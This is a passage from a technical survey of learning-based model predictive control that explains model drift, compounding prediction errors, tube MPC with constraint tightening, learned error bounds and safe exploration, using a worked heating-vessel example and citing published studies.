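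Slow wear is harder to study on hardware because it takes so long, so most experiments imitate it. *BALLAST* (2026) simulates an industrial plant in which a digital twin, a model that runs alongside the plant, screens control actions before the plant carries them out. When the twin's actuators differed from the plant's by 10 per cent, the tracking error rose by 85 per cent, but only one violation occurred in 50 runs. The model needed retraining once the difference exceeded about 15 per cent. The experiment altered only the twin, so it tests the effect of an outdated model but not the other effects of wear. In *T2S-MPC* (2026), a disturbance drifted steadily, and errors grew over time for both a conventional predictive controller and one with a neural network.

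A test of a learned model reveals drift only if some of the test data come from a different time than the training data. *Learning-Based Dynamics Modeling and Robust Control for Tendon-Driven Continuum Robots* (2026) trained on data from five days and used recordings from a separate day to test for drift.

Replacing a worn part can be more dangerous than letting it wear further. Suppose the heater's learned b of 1.0 was correct for a worn heating element. As the element weakens further, the model overestimates the heat and the vessel stays below its limit. When a technician then fits a new element with a b of 1.2, the model underestimates the heat, and the vessel can exceed its limit even though the predicted temperature stays below it.

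Frequent retraining would shorten that period, but *Physical AI* (2026) warns that retraining after every deviation can teach a model to compensate for a machine that is deteriorating. A loose camera mount, for example, needs repair and recalibration. If the model learns to compensate for it instead, the predictions stay accurate and no longer reveal the fault.

### Errors that grow over the horizon

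A controller that plans ten steps ahead usually applies its model ten times, feeding each prediction into the next step. Rao and colleagues show how errors build up in this process. Training typically minimises the error of a single step that starts from a measured state, but in use only the first step starts from one. Each later step starts from a prediction, so it inherits the earlier errors and adds its own.

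*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a short bound on the result. Let ε be the largest error the model can make in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which the model can stretch the distance between two starting states in one step. The error e then satisfies

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε

because the old error is multiplied by at most L and a new one is added. Starting from zero, the error after K steps is at most

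ε·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

The heater has an L of 0.9. At 8 kilowatts, its one-step error is 1.6 degrees. The error grows to 3.0 degrees after two steps and 4.3 after three, but it never exceeds 16 degrees, which is the gap between the planned 80 degrees and the real 96. The unstable example has an L of 1.2, so its error bound after ten steps is 26 times the one-step error and keeps rising.

This makes the horizon hard to choose. The cart ran off its track because its controller looked only two steps ahead, but a longer horizon relies on less accurate predictions. *Data-Driven Physics Embedded Dynamics with Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupeds* (2026) found that, with a black-box neural network as the model, a four-legged robot's performance deteriorated significantly once the controller planned more than eight steps ahead. A model with physical laws built in had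 much smaller errors over long horizons.

### An optimiser that selects the optimistic errors

The plan and the model's error are related, although the discussion so far has treated them as unrelated. The optimiser compares many plans and picks the one with the best prediction, which can be good either because the plan is good or because the model's error makes it look better than it is.

Suppose a vessel has two heaters, and its temperature must be at least 80 degrees at the lowest possible power. Each heater actually adds 1.0 degree per kilowatt, but the learned model uses 0.9 for the first and 1.1 for the second, so its errors average zero. The vessel starts at 78 degrees and would cool to 70.2 without heating, so it needs 9.8 degrees of heating to reach 80. If an operator splits 9.8 kilowatts evenly between the heaters, the two errors cancel and the vessel reaches exactly 80 degrees,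 as predicted. The optimiser uses only the second heater because it is more efficient in the model. It applies 8.9 kilowatts, which satisfies the constraint with a predicted temperature of 80 degrees, but the vessel reaches only 79.1 and violates it.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) looked for this effect in world models, neural networks that predict how a robot's actions will change a scene. In one simulated task, an agent has to get through a door in a wall to the other side. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones near those, and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round.

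The predicted cost kept falling, as it should, but the success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds and then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems at some point, but for 64 of them it had replaced that plan with a failing one by the end of the usual 30 rounds. Seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent.

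Tian and colleagues also tried limiting every action to the range of the training data, a kind of input constraint. This reduced the losses in the wall task from 52 to 37 per cent. It made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because nearly all the actions were already within the range and the model's errors came only from how they were combined.

Two other simulation studies found less exploitation of model errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based planners, which might be expected to exploit errors more efficiently, with sampling-based planners. All of them overestimated their results by nearly the same amount, about 2.1 units at a horizon of 10 steps and 2.5 at 30. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual results in a two-link pendulum swing-up task, and suggests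 that a short horizon and replanning at every step limit the model's errors.

Replanning probably explains part of the disagreement, since Tian and colleagues mostly executed whole plans without new measurements, but it doesn't explain all of it. In the cube task, the planner replanned and succeeded 70 per cent of the time. Adding a penalty for plans whose actions did not match the predicted movements raised the rate to 81 per cent, so replanning had left some failures that the penalty could prevent. Model quality also matters. In the wall task, the failing plans exploited position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images.

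None of these tasks imposed a hard output limit like the heater's. Such a limit makes the selection stricter, because a plan that would really take the vessel to 81 degrees can pass the check only if the model underestimates the temperature by at least a degree. Of the plans that would break the limit, the constraint therefore allows exactly those that the model wrongly predicts will stay within it.

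### How much error does an unmodified controller tolerate?

Every industrial predictive controller has a somewhat wrong model, yet most work. Theorists have argued over whether this is luck. Grimm and colleagues (2004) constructed predictive controllers that are stable when the model is exact but lose stability under arbitrarily small disturbances. Researchers later proved that large classes of controllers tolerate small errors without modification, a property called inherent robustness. *Beyond inherent robustness* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) reviews and extends these results.

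V(x) is the lowest cost the controller can plan from state x. With an exact model and a suitable terminal set, V falls at every step until the plant reaches its target. With a model error, the plant reaches a slightly different state from the one predicted. If V is continuous, its value there is close to the predicted value, so it still falls. If V jumps, a tiny error can put the plant on the higher-cost side of the jump and cancel the entire decrease expected from that step.

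A driver's route can show such a jump. At one point a car can just make a left turn, but a centimetre further on it has to drive around the block. If the optimal plan always leaves the turn to the last possible moment, and the real car always slides a centimetre too far, the car will circle the block forever, even though it arrives in every plan. The same happens if it slides only half a centimetre.

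Grimm and colleagues proved that continuity of V is sufficient for robustness, and V jumps in all their counterexamples. With a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear limits, V is continuous wherever the problem has a solution. V can jump when a nonlinear model is combined with hard limits on the state or a demanding terminal constraint. The two results are therefore compatible, and which one applies to a given controller depends on the conditions it meets.

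Kuntz and Rawlings require continuous model and cost functions, limits on the inputs only, a cost that grows with the distance from the target, and a terminal set with a control rule that makes the terminal cost fall. Under these conditions, if the model error is smaller than some δ, the plant ends up near its target, at a distance that shrinks as the error shrinks. They call this robust stability.

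Their new result is about strong stability, which means the plant reaches the exact target despite the error. It also requires a quadratic cost, a plant whose equations have continuous derivatives, and a resting point that the error does not move. A cart meets the last condition because it can stand still at its target whatever its brakes are like. The heater doesn't, because the power needed to hold a given temperature depends on b.

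One of their examples shows how generous the tolerance can be. A tank or a vehicle follows

x(k+1) = x(k) + (1 + θ)·u(k), with −1 ≤ u(k) ≤ 1

and the controller assumes that θ is zero. With a horizon of two steps, the plant still reaches its target for every θ between −1 and 7/3, so the input may be more than three times as strong as the model assumes. Above 7/3 the plant overshoots again and again without settling, but the input limit keeps the swings bounded. Below −1 the input acts in the wrong direction and the state runs away.

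A plant can converge to its target and still break a limit on the way. If θ is 1 and the state starts at 3, the next values are 1, −0.2 and 0.04. The state converges quickly, but if it had to stay at or above zero, the second step would violate that limit.

The theorems do not cover that case. Kuntz and Rawlings leave out state constraints because, they explain, there is no guarantee that a controller designed without regard to errors will keep finding a solution when those constraints are hard. If the heater's true b were 2.0, for example, the first command of 9.8 kilowatts would take the vessel to 89.8 degrees. Above 88.9 degrees no permitted power satisfies the output limit, so the controller would have no plan, and a proof about its next plan would not apply. Soft output limits avoid this problem and are compatible with the more general theorem, but they allow the violation.

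The theorems also establish that a tolerable error size exists but don't give its value. For plants with several inputs, it can be very small. Kuntz and Rawlings cite linear examples, going back to Doyle in 1978, in which arbitrarily small changes to the gains can destabilise the system. An engineer with a learned model would need to know both the model's error and the particular plant's tolerance to conclude that the controller is stable. To conclude that it respects an output limit, the engineer has to include the error in the design. Schoellig and colleagues explain that this means describing the error as either a bounded disturbance or a probability distribution.

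## Can a safety margin restore the guarantee?

If an engineer knows how wrong the model can be, a stricter limit on the prediction can keep the plant within the true limit. Suppose the heater's learned b of 1.0 is off by at most 0.2. The heater delivers at most 10 kilowatts, so the next temperature can differ from its prediction by at most 2 degrees. If the controller keeps the next predicted temperature at or below 78 degrees, the actual temperature cannot exceed 80.

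Control engineers call this constraint tightening. At 78 degrees, the controller now applies 7.8 kilowatts instead of 9.8, and the vessel reaches 79.6 degrees and then settles at 79.3. Unlike bias correction, the margin also prevents the first overshoot.

For the heater, a margin on the first prediction is enough. Turning off the power brings the vessel from 80 degrees to 72, so the next optimization problem always has a solution. But the cart on its track may need all the remaining steps of its plan to stop in time, so those steps need margins too.

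### Margins over a longer plan

Errors build up over the plan, so later steps need wider margins. With up to 2 new degrees per step, the earlier bound on this growth gives, after j steps, an error of at most

2·(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(j−1)) = 20·(1 − 0.9^j)

The margin is 13 degrees after ten steps, so the tenth predicted temperature would have to stay below 67 degrees. If the plant's factor were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the ten-step margin would be 32 degrees.

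These margins are so wide because they assume that nobody corrects the plan along the way. The controller will in fact measure the temperature at every step, and it can include its own future corrections in the plan. Let ŷ be the planned temperature, v the planned power and e = y − ŷ the deviation. If the controller commits to applying u = v − 0.4·e, then

e(k+1) = 0.5·e(k) + (b − 1)·u(k)

The feedback halves the old deviation, and the model error again adds at most 2 degrees.

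| Step | Factor 0.9, no feedback | Factor 1.1, no feedback | Feedback that halves the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 31.9 | 4.0 |
| Eventually | 20 | no bound | 4 |

The plan must also reserve power for the corrections. A deviation of 4 degrees calls for a correction of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 kilowatts, so the plan has to leave that much free at each end of the range and stay between 1.6 and 8.4 kilowatts. Stronger feedback reduces the output margin but reserves more power. Feedback that cancels the whole deviation would need a margin of only 2 degrees but reserve 1.8 kilowatts, while feedback that leaves 80 per cent of it would need a margin of 10 degrees but reserve only 1 kilowatt.

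### Tube predictive control

The planned trajectory and the margins around it form a tube that contains the real trajectory for every allowed error. Tube MPC optimises the centre line and requires the whole tube to stay within the limits. For a plant with several states, the margins become sets. Suppose the plant follows x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + d(k), where d contains everything the linear model misses and always lies in a known set W. With a feedback matrix K, the tube's cross-section after i steps is

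R_i = W ⊕ (A+BK)·W ⊕ … ⊕ (A+BK)^(i−1)·W

The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. With X and U as the permitted states and inputs, the controller then requires

x̄_i ∈ X ⊖ R_i,  u_i ∈ U ⊖ K·R_i,  x̄_N ∈ X_f ⊖ R_N

where X ⊖ R contains the points that stay in X whichever element of R is added to them. For the heater, X ⊖ R₁ is the set of temperatures up to 78.

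Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, prove the following theorem. It needs these assumptions:

- X, U and W are polytopes, meaning bounded convex sets with flat faces.
- The designer knows A, B and W, and the model error lies in W for every permitted state and input.
- The controller measures the whole state without noise. (If the noise is bounded, the designer can add it to W.)
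- K stabilises the linear model.
- A non-empty terminal set X_f exists in which the feedback rule respects all limits, and which the plant then never leaves, whatever errors in W occur.
- The first optimisation problem has a solution.

Under these assumptions, the problem has a solution at every later step, and the real states and inputs always satisfy their limits.

The proof reuses the shifted plan from the proof of recursive feasibility, except that the plant now reaches x₁ plus some error. Suppose the vessel ends up the full 2 degrees too hot. Feedback then reduces the error to 1 degree at the old plan's second step and half a degree at its third. The old plan had margins of 3 and 3.5 degrees at those steps, which leaves 2 and 3 degrees, the margins required at the new plan's first and second steps.

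The argument requires only that the old plan met its constraints, not that it was the best plan, so a solver that runs out of time can return any plan that passes the checks.

A designer could avoid tubes by checking the plan against every combination of extreme errors. Rosolia and Borrelli (2019) point out in *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* that the computation this takes grows exponentially with the horizon. The heater has two extreme errors per step, which makes 1,024 combinations over ten steps. With three independent errors per step, there would be about a billion. With a tube, the designer computes the sets R_i in advance, so the controller still solves an ordinary quadratic program with slightly stricter limits.

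*Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005) describes a well-known variant in which the optimiser also chooses where the centre line starts, so the measured state only has to lie inside the tube.

### A learned model for the cost, a fixed model for the constraints

The theorem needs a bound on the error of the model in the constraints, and for a neural network that keeps learning such a bound is hard to get. Aswani and colleagues avoid the problem by running two models side by side with the same planned inputs:

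x̃(i+1) = A·x̃(i) + B·u(i) + O(x̃(i), u(i))

x̄(i+1) = A·x̄(i) + B·u(i)

O is the learned correction, which may come from regression, a neural network or any other method. The controller computes the cost from x̃ and checks the tightened constraints on x̄. A bad correction can therefore lead to a poor plan, but never to one that breaks the limits, provided W is right.

Suppose the heater's learned model is badly wrong and estimates b as 0.1. The controller then treats the heater as weak and requests full power all the time. At 78 degrees, the fixed model, with b at 1.0 and a margin of 2 degrees, still allows only 7.8 kilowatts.

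Aswani and colleagues keep the learned model out of the constraints because it might not be better than the nominal model. If the designer knows only that the learned correction lies in some set P, the learned model's worst error lies in W ⊕ P. This set is larger than W, so using the learned model in the constraints would require larger margins.

They tested the idea on a quadrotor whose learning algorithm corrected the entries of A and B in flight. In some experiments they deliberately made the algorithm unstable so that it learned a wrong model, and the controller still kept the aircraft from crashing. With the learning working properly, the quadrotor overshot less than under ordinary linear MPC and could catch ping-pong balls. In a simulated jet-engine compressor, the learned correction brought the plant to its operating point faster than linear MPC did, but each step took 0.9 seconds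 to compute, far longer than the plant's sampling interval of 0.01 seconds.

The separation has two weaknesses. The margins never shrink, however much the controller learns, and somebody still has to supply W. Aswani and colleagues call the assumption of a bounded error unrestrictive, because a continuous error on a bounded range always has a maximum. That proves a bound exists but doesn't give its value. They suggest using the errors left over after fitting the model, but these reflect only the conditions in the data. The model fitted to the old thermostat's record, for example, left no errors even though it was badly wrong. For the compressor, they calculated a bound from a known equation and then added a margin by judgement.

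### Parameter sets that shrink

For linear models, there are ways to calculate the bound from data. The simplest use of such a bound is to treat errors in A and B as one large disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues write it as

w̃ = Δ_A·x + Δ_B·u + w

where Δ_A and Δ_B are the errors in the two matrices. If the heater's factor of 0.9 were also uncertain by 0.01, this would add 0.8 degrees at a temperature of 80. A draught of up to half a degree would bring the total to 3.3 degrees per step.

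This treatment ignores the fact that b is the same at every step. Set-membership estimation uses this fact by maintaining the set of parameter values consistent with every measurement so far, given a bound on the disturbance. Suppose b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, draughts change the temperature by at most 0.5 degrees per step, and a step at 5 kilowatts leaves the vessel 5.8 degrees warmer than cooling alone would. Then b must lie between 5.3/5 = 1.06 and 6.3/5 = 1.26, which the earlier range narrows to 1.06 to 1.2. If a later step at 8 kilowatts adds 9.9 degrees, only 1.175 to 1.2 remains. The model error at full power has then fallen from 2 degrees to about an eighth of a degree.

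Each measurement can only remove values from the set, so a plan that was safe for the old set is also safe for the new one. The proof of recursive feasibility therefore still holds during learning.

The controller can also take into account measurements it has not yet taken. A step at 5 kilowatts will confine b to a range 0.2 wide, whatever the thermometer shows, because the width is twice the largest draught divided by the power. The plan can therefore use smaller margins for its later steps from the start. *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) builds this into a tube controller for nonlinear robots. In simulations of a simple car with two unknown parameters, learning reduced the volume of the position tube to 18 per cent of what it was without learning when the unknown effects acted through the same channels as the controls, and to 53 per cent when they did not.

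Applying power also helps the controller learn b, since a step at zero kilowatts reveals nothing about it. Srinivasan and colleagues added a term to the cost function that rewards informative plans. With this term, a simulated quadrotor that had to learn the wind first climbed to an altitude with weaker random disturbances, where it could measure the wind more precisely, and then flew to its goal. On a simpler simulated quadrotor, the median solution took 5.5 of the 50 milliseconds available, compared with 188 and 887 milliseconds for two earlier methods. The group also flew a small drone, a Crazyflie, that learned in flight how strongly its thrust accelerates it.

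### Starting without a known parameter set

Most of these methods assume that the engineer starts with a set that certainly contains the true parameters. The group that studied learning under unbounded noise with input limits tried to remove this assumption in a second paper from July 2026, *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026). They derive the first set from data, with a stated probability that it contains the true parameters.

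Before the controller starts, the plant runs under a simple policy with small random changes to the input. A least-squares fit then gives estimates of A and B, and a theorem gives a radius around them. After k measurements the radius has roughly the form

(√γ·‖θ‖ + σ·√(logarithmic terms)) / √(c·k)

θ denotes the true entries of A and B, γ is a small weight that keeps the fit stable, σ measures the noise, and c measures how strongly the inputs and the noise excite the plant. Halving the radius takes about four times as much data. The controller turns each radius into a range for every entry and keeps only the values that were also in all the earlier ranges.

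The tube is homothetic, meaning that all its cross-sections have the same shape but can differ in size and position. Raković, Kouvaritakis and colleagues, in *Simple Homothetic Tube Model Predictive Control*, were among the first to propose this. The advantage is that the optimiser chooses the sizes along with the plan, so the tube can be narrow where the plan causes little error. For the heater with feedback, the half-width α would follow

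α(i+1) = 0.58·α(i) + 0.2·v(i)

The factor is 0.58 because the feedback is weakest when the true value of b is 0.8. At a planned power of 5 kilowatts, the half-width settles at 2.4 degrees, whereas the fixed tube must have a half-width of 4 degrees at any power.

The guarantee requires four assumptions. The disturbances are independent from step to step, have zero mean and a known maximum size, and affect every state with a variance no smaller than a known value. The initial data stay bounded, and there are enough of them for the radius to apply. One feedback matrix stabilises every plant in the first parameter set, and a suitable terminal set exists. If the first optimisation problem also has a solution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the problem stays solvable and all the limits hold at every later step.

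This is stronger than the group's earlier bound, which applied to each moment separately. With δ = 0.01, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that no violation ever occurs. The stronger result is possible because the noise now has a maximum.

The guarantee still has two gaps. The formula for the radius contains ‖θ‖, the size of the parameters the controller is learning, so the engineer has to supply an upper bound for it. A crude bound may be enough, because γ is small and the term shrinks as data arrive. The guarantee also begins only when the predictive controller takes over, so nothing enforces the output limits while the plant produces its first data. For unstable plants, Lei and colleagues suggest collecting these data in many short runs, with a reset after each.

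The numerical example is a single simulated run. The plant has two states, and without control one of its modes grows by about 44 per cent per step. The disturbances reach 0.1. The input must stay between −2 and 2, the first state between −3 and 3, and the second between −0.4 and 3. The plant started at (2, 1) and stayed inside the predicted tube and within every limit. One run can show that the optimisation problem is solvable, but it can't test a claim about probabilities.

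### Linear systems that need exponentially many data

The constant c in the radius can be extremely small. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, proved that for some families of linear systems no method can avoid this. For a certain accuracy ε and failure probability δ, every method needs at least

N ≥ 4^(n−3) / (3ε²) · log(1/δ)

measurements in the worst case, where n is the number of states. Each further state multiplies this minimum by four, so going from five states to ten multiplies it by 1,024.

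The hard cases are chains in which each state only weakly drives the next. Suppose ten vessels stand in a row, with a heater on the last one, and each vessel passes on half of its temperature swing to its neighbour. A 10-degree swing in the last vessel becomes a swing of about 0.04 degrees in the second. To learn how strongly the second vessel affects the first, an engineer would have to detect the effect of that 0.04-degree swing among the first vessel's own disturbances.

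Stronger inputs would help, but Tsiamis and Pappas show that their energy would have to grow exponentially with the length of the chain, and a real heater has a maximum power. Adding actuators works better. In their simulations of a similar chain, the required data grew much more slowly when an input acted on every second state. If noise or inputs act directly on every state, the required data grow only polynomially.

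The result does not contradict that of Lei and colleagues, because they assume that the disturbances affect every state. An engineer should check this assumption before relying on their radius, since actuator noise often reaches only part of a machine.

Tsiamis and Pappas measure the error in the parameters. A follow-up, *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022), found that the exponential dependence can persist when the goal is to control the system well. The first result does not imply the second, because a coupling too weak to detect might also be too weak to matter for control.

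### Margins for recorded trajectories

A controller that plans directly with recorded trajectories has no A or B whose errors an engineer could bound. If the recorded input varied enough for Willems' lemma to apply, the controller's errors come from noise in the recordings. The lemma requires the input to be persistently exciting of order L + n, where L is the window length and n is the number of states. This means that in the table of all overlapping input windows of length L + n, no row is a linear combination of the other rows. With ten-step windows, the heater's recording must have at least 21 steps.

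Gorbani, Elobaid and colleagues (2025), in *Data-fused Model Predictive Control with Guarantees*, bound the effect of noise for a humanoid robot that flies with jet engines. Known physics describes the robot's motion, while recordings describe the engines. For the recorded part, the difference between the real and the predicted output is at most

c·(ε·(‖g‖₁ + 1) + ‖σ₀‖) + ε·‖g‖₁ + ‖σ‖

Here ε is the largest measurement noise, g contains the weights on the recorded windows, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The slack σ lets the noisy windows fit the latest measurements, σ₀ is the initial part of σ, and c describes how strongly an error in the starting state affects later outputs.

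The weights also multiply the noise. If a thermometer is off by up to 0.1 degrees, the term ε·‖g‖₁ is 0.1 degrees for a plan that averages two windows with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.9 degrees for a plan with weights of 5 and −4. Both pairs add up to one, but the second plan relies on a small difference between two large, noisy quantities. This is one reason such controllers penalise large weights.

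In principle, a designer could subtract the bound from the output limits, but c depends on the engines' dynamics, and the recordings were supposed to remove the need to know those. Gorbani and colleagues mention tightening the limits as one way to keep the problem solvable, but they instead place stricter requirements on the reference and the penalties. Their hard output limits therefore apply to the predictions without a margin. Their proofs also assume linear dynamics. Because jet engines are nonlinear, the researchers keep replacing old recordings with new ones. In simulation, the robot followed its targets better than it did with a purely physical model.

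Beerwerth and colleagues showed on small racing cars that planning from recordings is fast and accurate enough for real hardware, but they did not test whether a margin would have kept the cars within a hard limit.

### What the margin costs

A margin large enough for the worst case keeps the plant further from its limit than necessary in every other case. The table shows the temperature at which the vessel settles for different true values of b. In the last column, the controller is given the range 0.8 to 1.2 for b and enforces 0.9·y + 1.2·u ≤ 80, so its margin shrinks as the power decreases.

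| True b | No margin | Fixed margin of 2 degrees | Margin that depends on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| 1.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 78.4 |
| 1.2 | 81.4 | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| 1.4 (outside the bound) | 82.4 | 80.3 | 81.2 |

If the learned model happens to be exactly right, the fixed margin unnecessarily rules out 2 degrees of useful temperature range, so operators always have a reason to shrink such margins. A more detailed description of the error recovers part of that range, and learning can recover more.

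A large enough margin rules out every plan. Suppose a recipe requires at least 77 degrees and the vessel's limit is 80. With an error of up to 2 degrees in either direction, the predicted temperature would have to be at least 79 and at most 78, which is impossible, even though 7.85 kilowatts might hold the real vessel near the middle of the allowed range. The problem has a solution only once the engineer has narrowed the error in b to 0.15. Aswani and colleagues acknowledge that the terminal set can also be empty, in which case their theorem doesn't apply.

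Sometimes the tightened constraint set is empty because no controller could meet the constraints. For the unstable plant x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k), with inputs between −1 and 1, the designer must reserve at least 1.2 times the largest disturbance for feedback. If that disturbance is above 5/6, the reserve exceeds the input range, and no controller could keep the state within any fixed bound. In other cases, the set is empty only because the designer lumped several errors together or chose a poor feedback matrix. The solver reports infeasibility either way, so the engineer has to find out which cause applies.

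### When the bound is false

Suppose a technician fits a heating element whose b is 1.4, although the engineer assumed at most 1.2. At 78 degrees the controller with the fixed margin applies 7.8 kilowatts, and the vessel reaches 81.1 degrees before settling at 80.3. The violation is small because the margin allowed for errors at 10 kilowatts, a power the controller never uses here. The controller with the power-dependent margin settles at 81.2, almost a degree higher, because it had removed the unused part of the margin, which was the only protection against an error outside the bound.

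Srinivasan and colleagues measured the effect of removing the error bound from a controller that approximates a nonlinear robot with a linear model. With the bound on the approximation error included, the simulated car stayed inside its tube at every step. When they removed it, the tube shrank to about a fifth of its volume, and under worst-case disturbances the car was inside it at only 97.8 per cent of the steps. An earlier method that also ignores this error had larger tubes, but in a different test the system stayed inside them at only 95.5 per cent of the steps. Once the car leaves the tube, the proof no longer rules out hitting an obstacle, although the car may still avoid one.

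If the assumed bound is too small, a controller that learns by elimination can permanently discard the true parameter value. Suppose the engineer assumes that draughts change the vessel's temperature by at most 0.5 degrees, but they can change it by 1.5. If the true b is 1.2, a step at 5 kilowatts during a strong draught might add only 4.5 degrees. The controller restricts b to between 0.8 and 1.0, which excludes the true value. In still air, it then holds the vessel at about 80.9 degrees, and the next measurement implies a b between 1.13 and 1.27, which does not overlap the remaining range.

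An empty parameter set proves that one of the assumptions was wrong, and so does a single prediction error larger than W allows. A controller can check for both at every step with very little computation. It still needs a rule for what to do when a check fails, because the tube and the guarantee of a solvable problem are then no longer justified. When the solver finds no solution, the algorithm of Lei and colleagues continues with the last feasible plan and its feedback, then uses the feedback alone once that plan runs out. The actuator therefore gets a command in every cycle, but the vessel may already be above its limit by then.

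## Can a learned model say how wrong it may be?

A tube keeps the plant within its limits only if the engineer has a correct bound on the model error. For a linear model, the engineer can calculate this bound from data and a known maximum disturbance. Bounding the error of a nonlinear model is harder, because the engineer can't infer the error at one operating point from the error measured at another without assuming something about how the plant behaves in between. Methods for bounding this error differ mainly in the assumptions they require.

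### The band of a Gaussian process

Let z stand for the state and input together, and let g(z) be the error of an existing model at z. An engineer has recorded this error at several points and chosen a kernel k, the formula for how strongly the errors at two points are related. The Gaussian process then gives a mean and a variance for the error at any z:

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ·(K + λ²I)⁻¹·e

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ·(K + λ²I)⁻¹·k(z)

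The vector e lists the recorded errors, and λ² is the variance of their noise. K contains the kernel values between all pairs of recorded points, k(z) contains those between z and each recorded point, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the recorded errors. Without data, the variance is k(z, z), and measurements near z reduce it. The confidence band runs from μ − β·σ to μ + β·σ, where the engineer must choose or calculate β.

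For the heater, g is the heat that the learned model leaves out, which is 0.2 degrees per kilowatt because the model uses 1.0 for b instead of 1.2. Suppose the engineer picks the kernel k(u, u′) = 4·exp(−(u − u′)²/18), so that σ is 2 degrees everywhere before any measurement. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and β is 2. The table gives the band for the missing heat after one measurement at 5 kilowatts and after a second at 7.

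| Power | True missing heat | Band after one measurement | Band after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kW | 1.0 | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.2 |
| 8 kW | 1.6 | 0.6 ± 3.2 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| 10 kW | 2.0 | 0.2 ± 3.9 | 0.9 ± 2.8 |

A cautious controller plans with the upper edge of the band. At 78 degrees it applies at most 6.8 kilowatts after the first measurement and 7.8 after the second, while an exact model would allow 8.2. Unlike a single fixed bound, the band gives a narrow margin where the engineer has data and a wide one elsewhere.

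### The smoothness bound

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, point out that reliable error estimates are impossible for arbitrary functions. They therefore assume that g is a weighted sum of kernel functions, g(z) = Σ αₗ·k(z, zₗ), and that its norm ‖g‖ is at most a known number B. The norm is large if the function is large or varies quickly by the standards of the kernel. Under this assumption, and with suitably limited noise, the true error lies inside the band at every state and input at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

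β = B + 4λ·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

The quantity γ is the most that the given number of measurements could reveal about g.

The simplest kernel, k(u, u′) = u·u′, shows what B means. It permits only straight lines, g(u) = θ·u, whose norm is |θ|. Setting B to 0.2 therefore means assuming that the learned b is off by at most 0.2, the same bound the engineer had to supply for the fixed margin. More flexible kernels permit many more shapes, but the engineer still has to supply B. Data cannot confirm B, because a narrow spike between two measured points would give the function a large norm without changing either measurement.

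### What 99 per cent means over 1,000 steps

An engineer can turn a probability distribution for the next temperature into a chance constraint, such as P(y ≤ 80) ≥ 0.99. If the prediction error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, this is equivalent to ŷ + 2.33·σ ≤ 80, where ŷ is the mean predicted temperature. If σ is 1 degree, ŷ can be at most about 77.7 degrees.

That constraint applies to each step separately. If the steps were independent, the chance of 1,000 steps without a violation would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of no violation in 1,000 steps, the chance of a violation in each step would have to be about 0.001 per cent, and the controller would have to aim for 75.7 degrees.

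Model errors at different steps are usually far from independent, because the plant stays the same. Suppose a factory has 100 vessels, and one of them has a heater stronger than the engineer's range allows. If that vessel exceeds its limit at every step and the others never do, a randomly chosen vessel has a 99 per cent chance of satisfying the limit at each step, and also a 99 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. A per-step guarantee doesn't distinguish this case from one in which every vessel occasionally exceeds its limit.

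| Guarantee | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Per step | At each step, the chance of a violation is at most 1% | An average of 10 violations in 1,000 steps |
| Whole trajectory | The chance of any violation, ever, is at most 1% | One machine in 100 that violates its limit any number of times |
| Average | The expected total of all violations is below a cap | A few very large violations, if most runs have none |

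Some reinforcement-learning methods guarantee only that constraints hold on average. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues object in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a cap on the expected total violation still permits arbitrarily large and frequent violations.

### Exploring with a way back

Koller and colleagues introduced safe exploration by predictive control with a Gaussian process in 2018. Their controller, SafeMPC, has a safety guarantee for the whole trajectory. It may visit states where the model is uncertain, but only if it has a plan for returning to a known safe set.

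The controller represents its uncertainty about the state as an ellipsoid. For each planned step, it moves the ellipsoid forward with a linear approximation of the known physics, then enlarges it by the width of the confidence band and a bound on the approximation error. The plan also includes feedback that shrinks the ellipsoid, as in tube MPC. Every ellipsoid must stay within the limits, and the last one must lie in the safe set, where a given simple controller can keep the plant indefinitely. If the solver finds no new plan, the controller continues with the old one, which ends in the safe set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plant therefore never violates a limit.

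The experiment's task was to keep a simulated pendulum upright with a weak motor. SafeMPC began with 25 measurements from inside the safe set and then steered toward the states with the largest σ. With a horizon of one step, it could go only one step outside the safe set and soon stopped learning much. A horizon of four steps gave the most information. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was so large that the controller became too cautious, especially at first.

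### Testing a plan against many possible models

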